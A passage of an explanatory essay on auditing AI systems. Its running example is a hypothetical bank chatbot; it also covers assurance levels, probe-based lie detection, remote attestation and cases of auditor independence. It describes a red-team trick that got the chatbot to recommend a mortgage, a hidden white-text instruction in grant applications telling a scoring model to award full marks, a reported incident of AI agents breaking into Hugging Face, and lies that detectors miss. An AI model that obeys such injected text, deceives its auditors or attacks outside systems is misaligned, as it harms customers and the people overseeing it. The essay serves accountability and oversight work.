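| Inventory entry | Purpose: explain mortgages, estimate affordability, refer customers to staff. Forbidden: recommending a particular mortgage | Evaluation E-19; finding R-46 |
| Evaluation report | Configuration 9e41 estimated affordability correctly in 285 of 300 cases | Configuration hash 9e41 |
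| Latest red-team finding | Testers got an earlier configuration to recommend a mortgage by asking which one it would choose. The attack failed in all 20 retests of configuration 9e41 | Approval A-61 |
| Approval | The head of mortgages approved configuration 9e41 for 20% of mobile users on 1 May, citing E-19 and R-46 | |

The bank had tested and approved this configuration, so the reviewer can rule out an unauthorised release. But BankGPT broke a restriction in the inventory that the evaluation never tested. The retest was also small. An attack that fails in all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, so the weakness may remain after the repair.

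Each step of the trace depends on an identifier that appears in two records. Ojewale and colleagues' log entries identify the model, dataset and deployment, but details such as the prompt go into a free-form field, so the evaluation and the deployment should also share a hash of the whole configuration. The bank also needs identifiers for the use case, the finding, the approval and the conversation.

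The conversation number matters because the customer may have only a screenshot. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues' software can log hashes of questions and answers instead of the text, but nobody can match a hash to a screenshot that cuts off the last line. If BankGPT displays the conversation number, the customer can quote it.

The log entry must identify the deployment as well as the date. The bank in the example releases updates to some customers first, so two versions may be answering questions at the same time.

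Ojewale and colleagues expect the bank to interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice, even if the trace is unbroken. But with the trace, investigators don't have to reconstruct versions and approvals from memory.

### What a broken link leaves undecided

On 14 May, 20% of mobile users had configuration 9e41 and the rest had an older one. If the log entry doesn't identify the deployment, the reviewer cannot tell which configuration produced the advice, who approved that configuration or which evaluation applies to it. The bank can still see that the advice was unsuitable and compensate the customer.

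A reviewer can settle a claim despite a gap in the records if every possibility they leave open leads to the same verdict. For example, if the records don't show which of two configurations gave a piece of advice, but both had passed the same affordability test, the claim "a tested configuration gave this advice" is true either way.

Now suppose the log is complete but the evaluators ran E-19 with prompt 13. If the bank's list of evaluations is also complete, this contradicts the claim that it tested what it deployed. The records don't establish whether the deployed configuration would have met the accuracy threshold, because a new prompt can make a model better or worse. The bank could run the test now if it kept the configuration and the vendor still offers the underlying model. A good result would show that the configuration was accurate enough, but not that the bank had grounds to believe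 so in May.

Finally, suppose an engineer closed finding R-46 after changing the prompt, and nobody repeated the attack. The reviewer cannot tell whether the repair never worked or the customer came across a new weakness. In the first case, the bank released a fault its testers had reported; in the second, its testers missed one. Repeating the original attack on the preserved configuration might settle the question. Release software could have prevented the problem by blocking any configuration with an untested repair. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar rule for high-risk systems, requiring approval before every deployment.

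### Who can carry out the check

The bank's internal auditors could probably follow the whole trace. An internal audit department examines an organisation's risk management and controls and reports directly to the board, so the manager who launched BankGPT cannot easily suppress the auditors' findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* favours a mixed arrangement for AI developers, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides how much sensitive information each may see.

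The paper also distinguishes audits by how quickly their results go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour age fastest, because models and attacks keep changing, while findings about who may approve a release can hold for much longer. The paper cites an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a finding from an annual audit could be three releases old by the next audit. A bank could audit its approval procedures yearly and check a few deployments every month.

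A hired assessor brings skills the bank lacks, but usually answers the questions the bank asks and may need its permission to show anyone the report. An independent auditor works to criteria the bank did not write, with safeguards on payment and publication. A regulator may have the legal power to demand records, which the others lack, but it supervises many organisations and cannot examine each one closely. The customer can do little more alone than supply a conversation number and a copy of the advice.

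Carnegie Mellon University's prototype for third-party assurance, designed by Kim and colleagues, includes a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a grid for grading both the development process and its results, and a report template. The lowest of the four overall grades is reserved for cases where the assessor had too little access to judge, so a company cannot get a neutral result by refusing to share records.

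The researchers tried the method on two systems and interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used them. At a private firm, they found that managers had pushed for a document-tagging tool with little evidence that it was technically feasible. Its developers had hardly consulted the intended users, and the firm never deployed it. At a public agency, a user of a housing-assistance tool had no way to learn how the tool affected the people it was meant to help. Both projects had lost staff, and the housing tool had passed through three development teams. This turnover is a good reason to record approvals when they happen, because the people who remember the reasons may have left before a complaint arrives.

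The trials did not test the whole method, because the grid covers results as well as process and Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system. One of the six outside experts they consulted could not imagine any organisation the expert had worked with volunteering for such a review. The sponsors included the accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in assurance.

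### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor may conclude depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers:

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a permissible conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
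| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant communications, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
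| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods unknown to the designers; unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. An auditor at this level who read BankGPT's evaluation report would probably not discover that the evaluators had used a different prompt. An auditor at AAL-2 would be more likely to discover it, because they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one in use.

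The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It very roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

Tamper-evident logging first appears explicitly at AAL-4, though AAL-3 already includes cryptographic evidence of how a company trained its models. This late placement makes sense for a developer that might hide a training run in one of its data centres, because logs would have to cover all of its computers. A bank can start earlier because it can cheaply hash-chain BankGPT's log and send checkpoints to an outsider. Even a short audit would benefit from records that the bank could not have rewritten after learning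 of the audit.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI developers. They know what auditors lack, and their employers could benefit if audits became more common.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors would gain from that access and whether anything else could replace it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform three audit tasks. They varied each probe's access to the target model, its number of queries, and its size, a proxy for the auditor's computing power.

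One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with moderately large probes, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A short calculation shows why queries matter so much. Suppose an auditor asks BankGPT whether m men and m women can afford a loan, and the answer is yes for a share p of each group. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

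1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / m)

If p is one half, 50 queries per group give a margin of about 20 percentage points, and 5,000 give about 2. The outputs contain the information the auditor needs, but it is difficult to get enough of them.

Access mattered far more for detecting manipulation, in which a dishonest developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The layer nearest the input added 0.05 more, perhaps because it retained details of the question that later layers had lost.

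The remaining task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one internal layer, they reached 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Adding more layers barely improved the score. An auditor might therefore accept much less than full access, which would be easier for a company to agree to.

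But the probes had learned to recognise lies that a model tells when instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with the most data and full access, and more training data often lowered it further. An auditor who relied on such a probe could miss a kind of deception that nobody had thought to include in its training data.

The classifiers in the other two tasks were small and used invented data with five features, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to commercial systems. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to logs or documents, although they say others could use their method to do so. That would probably be the most useful comparison for BankGPT, because an auditor cannot use thousands of extra queries today to find out which version advised a customer in May.

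### Checking a model without disclosing it

Remote attestation could let an auditor confirm which model ran without receiving a copy of it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies the technique to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency has good reason to keep the model and scoring rubric secret, because applicants could tailor their proposals to them. But an applicant who appeals needs evidence that the agency used the rubric it declared.

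The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from other software, including the operating system. The check then works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash, called a measurement, of the software and settings in the environment.
3. It signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the processor's manufacturer has certified.
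4. The auditor checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the right one, and compares the measurement with that of the approved version.

The random number prevents the agency from reusing an old report. For each application, the system produces a signed, timestamped bundle containing the score, the measurement of the model and rubric, and hashes of the original file and the cleaned text the model read. The cleaning step looks for hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to award full marks, and the bundle includes a report of anything suspicious. If an employee changed the score afterwards, the signature would no longer match.

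The same technique could fix one of the weaknesses in the BankGPT trace. The proposal builds on earlier work that runs safety tests inside such environments, so that outsiders can verify which model the testers used. If an evaluation and a deployment produced the same measurement, an auditor would know that the bank had deployed what it tested, without trusting an identifier that an employee typed in. A vendor would also find it harder to give auditors a better model than customers receive.

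Attestation doesn't check fairness, and it requires auditors to trust the processor's manufacturer. Someone they trust must also have examined the approved version, since a matching measurement proves only that two versions are the same. A valid bundle also doesn't show whether the agency scored some applications outside the protected environment. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would avoid relying on the hardware, but according to the proposal they are far too slow for large language models.

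### Whether required audits change conduct

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit of the tools every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports an early check of 391 employers that found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

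The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. A missing report might mean that an employer used no such tool, considered its tool exempt or ignored the law. Without a public inventory of hiring tools, the researchers could not tell which.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that some employers did break the law and that the city department that enforces it failed to notice. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% went to the wrong place.

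The law also sets no pass mark. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. The employer must publish that figure but can keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it. Neither the researchers nor the Comptroller measured whether hiring became fairer, so the evidence is mainly about weak compliance and enforcement.

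A pollution experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence that the design of an audit affects conduct. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as legal, and their factories reduced pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, and chimney emissions are much easier to recheck than the behaviour of a language model.

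Illinois will test independent audits in a setting closer to AI safety. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a law signed in July 2026 makes it the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These developers are few and well known, so a missing audit should be easier to notice than in New York City. The audits' effect will depend more on what auditors can access and what happens after a bad result. California's frontier AI law has required developers to report certain safety incidents since January 2026, but Goyal and colleagues note that its definition of an incident was too narrow to cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

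### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An auditor who accepts no money from a company may still depend on it in other ways. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes a statement in METR's report that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

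OpenAI influenced the scope of the independent investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. noze gives a wider range, starting on 26 June, but with most of the work on the week from 7 July. By either account, OpenAI's own report covered more of what happened than the independent one.

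OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR says otherwise. Readers therefore need not guess whether a crucial finding is missing, though they still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

METR was similarly open about the limits of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR (2026) therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

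*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rules to reduce this dependence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, and standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to apply a similar rule at lower levels too, where companies may have just as strong an incentive to choose an agreeable auditor.

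For BankGPT, the bank's regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one at random and collect the fee from the bank. The auditor would choose which complaints to trace, because the bank would have an incentive to choose those with complete records. The contract should let the auditor publish the type of access it received and any request the bank refused, even if customers' details have to stay private.

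### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

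The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and responds that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their joint letter, the three say that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and deny leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

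Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the company's policies, the messages to METR, the email access records and the investigation's findings. The researchers' accounts are more specific than OpenAI's, but that doesn't make them more accurate, since a company may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees.

The dismissals could affect audits even if OpenAI's account is correct. Forlini reports that the researchers feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply cutting outside auditors' access. Employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may also tell an auditor less than they are allowed to. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing with the auditor, in writing, what each employee may share and who decides doubtful cases. The agreement would protect both staff and confidential information, and an investigator could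 later check a disputed message against it.

### Whether audits lend false credibility

Some critics argue that weak audits are worse than none, because customers and regulators become less vigilant when they see a favourable report. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations may use assurance for "performative compliance", completing the required steps without improving anything. This happened on a large scale in Gujarat, where auditors reported excessive pollution as legal.

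The less often bad systems pass an audit, the more a pass should reassure people. Suppose that half of all banks have adequate controls, and that these banks always pass. If a weak audit also passes 95% of the other banks, a pass raises the chance that a bank's controls are adequate from 50% to only 51%. If a strict audit passes just 20% of the inadequate banks, a pass raises the chance to 83%, but a customer who sees only a certificate cannot tell which audit the bank passed.

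Defenders of audits reply that the realistic alternative is often a company's unchecked account of itself. Even a limited audit can expose a missing test or an impossible date, and managers may keep better records if they expect someone to read them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. It proposes a new body to inspect the auditors, similar to the one that already inspects auditors of companies listed in the United States.

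These replies are convincing when a report makes its limits clear. For example, a reader who sees METR's warning about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol has little excuse for treating the evaluation as official approval. The replies are much less convincing when a company chooses the auditor, sets the questions and publishes only the verdict. Before relying on a favourable report about BankGPT, a regulator could ask how many complaints the auditor traced from end to end, who selected them, and how many traces ended at a missing record.
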